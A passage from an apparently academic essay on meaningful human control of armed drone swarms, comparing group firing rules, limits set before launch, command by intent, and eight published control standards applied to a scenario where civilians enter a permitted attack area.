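| Each drone acts only on its own classification | 0.06 |
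| One drone's classification sends all six | 0.35 |
| All six attack only if at least two classify it as a tank | 0.009 |

The drones are equally accurate in every row and could have identical limits on area, time and target, but the second rule is about 40 times as dangerous as the third. A commander who understands each drone but not the rule that connects them cannot foresee what the group will do. The third rule loses its advantage if the errors are not independent, for instance if poor light makes the bulldozer look like a tank to all six cameras.

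Limiting how often each drone can attack may not limit the group's attacks enough. The harm from one attack near a village might be acceptable when the harm from six would not be, but a rule of one attack per drone allows six drones to make six attacks. The commander could set a limit of three for the whole group, but the drones would then have to keep a shared count. If jamming split them into two groups of three and each group counted only its own attacks, the total could still reach six. Authorizing only three of the drones before launch, for one attack each, would preserve the limit, but the mission would achieve less if those three were lost or in the wrong place.

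Wood's argument can be extended to a group of agents only if the commander also understands how they affect each other and what they do when they lose contact. That is a lot to ask of someone choosing settings before a mission. Because Wood excludes learning in the field, his argument also doesn't cover planning agents whose memories change their behaviour, or swarms whose members alter their policies with experience.

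### Control at the time and control in advance

Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that machine autonomy is always bounded, just as human rationality is. The bounds are hard to set because commanders have to choose them before they know what will happen.

| Limit | What the commander settles before launch | What can go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the group may attack | Civilians enter the area |
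| Duration | How long the commander's judgement remains in force | Conditions change before the time is up |
| Target type | Which objects the group may attack | A crew surrenders, or civilians shelter beside a permitted vehicle |
| Number | The most attacks the group may make | The permitted attacks are on the wrong targets |

The limits work better together. In the valley example, the chance that civilians will arrive falls from about 19% to 10% when the search is halved from 40 minutes to 20. A narrow target type doesn't change that chance, but it reduces the risk that the drones will attack the civilians' vehicles.

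A person who decides at the time of the attack can respond to things nobody anticipated, such as a white flag made from a shirt. Limits set in advance cannot do that, but they protect better against predictable mistakes because they work without a communications link and apply as strictly to the hundredth decision as to the first. An army can use both while the link works. It is harder to decide what the machines may still do when the link fails and only the limits remain.

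### Commanding machines by intent

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which would give machines more freedom to act on their own within the commander's intent, much as a junior officer does. S. K. Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for something closer to fixed limits, and compared the instructions given to the machine with the advance directives patients write about their medical care.

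Some critics of meaningful human control take it to require direct oversight and the ability to intervene. They object that this wastes the machine's autonomy and creates a communications link that an opponent can attack. The disagreement is partly about definition, because much of what these critics propose would already count as meaningful human control under looser definitions.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives later.

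Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative. But the order did not make clear whether 5% was a limit or just a threshold for reporting, and the machine had to act on one reading. Its choice was reasonable because waiting could have killed the patient. With armed drones, by contrast, not attacking is usually safer for civilians. If drones could relax their limits whenever the link failed, those limits would disappear just when the commander had no other control. Designers therefore have to separate limits that a machine may relax from those it must always obey.

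The story is also not evidence that a real machine would interpret an order correctly, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the ending. They still use it to change an earlier assessment of whether machines can work under a commander's intent from "yes and no" to "yes". They also expect machines to divide missions and delegate the parts to other machines. Each handover adds a chance that a limit could be lost or changed.

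Annett and Giordano propose a more mathematical way to build intent into software in Breaking Defense. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, have a low frequency f, and quick reactions to events have a high one. A weighting, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum to produce S(f), which is what the agent does.

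The arrival of civilians is difficult for this model to handle because a sudden event triggers a permanent rule. If the software treats stopping as another quick reaction, the weighting might weaken it. A weight can also be too small to matter when the other weights are large, but the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for a valuable mission. Annett and Giordano include fixed constraints as well as weights, and in a case like this the system would have to rely mostly on the constraints. They also say responsibility should extend to the people who design and configure the system, which is sensible if those people's choices determine when it stops.

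### Civilians in the permitted area

A commander sends six armed drones to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. They may attack only in that valley, for only 40 minutes, and no more than three times. Reconnaissance has found no civilians. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link to the commander, but the drones can still exchange messages. Five minutes later, one drone's camera shows families walking past two of the vehicles.

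The table applies eight standards to an attack that would respect every limit the commander set. They include four that DiNapoli collects from organisations and his own, simpler test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank.

| Standard | Main requirements | May the drones attack? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | A commander who is fully aware of the target area, can react to changes and can quickly stop the attack | No, because the commander can do none of this |
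| CNAS, 2015 | Informed decisions, enough information to ensure legality, a tested weapon and trained operators | Unclear, because the decision was informed at launch but the information is out of date |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgement, possible intervention and accountability | No, because nobody can intervene |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, supervision, ability to intervene, operational limits and an operator who understands the system | No, because limits alone are not enough |
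| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | The system responds to the relevant moral reasons, and its actions trace back to a person who understands them | Not if the attack takes no account of the families |
| Wood | A competent user who can foresee the results and limit them | Control may exist, but the attack could still be illegal |
| DiNapoli | A person can understand and shape the system's outcomes | Depends on whether the commander knew how the drones would react to civilians |
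| Hepworth and colleagues | The machine acts within the commander's intent | Depends on what the intent says about civilians |

DiNapoli thinks requiring the ability to intervene is too strict, and points out that many countries already use defensive systems that would fail this test. But a ship's missile defence differs from a group of drones over a valley, because civilians are much less likely to enter the path of an incoming missile.

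The attack could still be legal with the families present, since proportionality allows some expected harm to civilians. But the commander expected no such harm, so nobody has weighed it against the value of two vehicles. The duty to call off the attack belongs to a person, and the only person who could do so doesn't know that anything has changed. The commander can meet that duty only before launch, by making sure the drones will hold fire if they detect civilians. An automatic halt could also satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, as long as the commander understood when it would operate.

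Such a rule has costs. Suppose any drone can halt all six, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm during the mission. About 47% of missions would then stop for no reason. The drones would also miss some attacks that the law allows, and an opponent could exploit the rule by moving its vehicles near civilians. (Using civilians as shields is illegal, but it does not cancel the attacker's duties towards them.)

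The halt must also reach every drone. If drones attack unless they are told to stop, jamming between them could leave one attacking after the others have detected the families. It would be safer to let a drone attack only if it had recently received an all-clear from the rest. An opponent could then prevent attacks by jamming. The competition argument is strongest here, because the commander would give up some military advantage to protect people who might not be there.

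If the drones cannot reliably recognise civilians, neither rule is enough. The commander can still send them to search the valley and report what they find, and limit attacks to times when a person can see the target and stop the attack.
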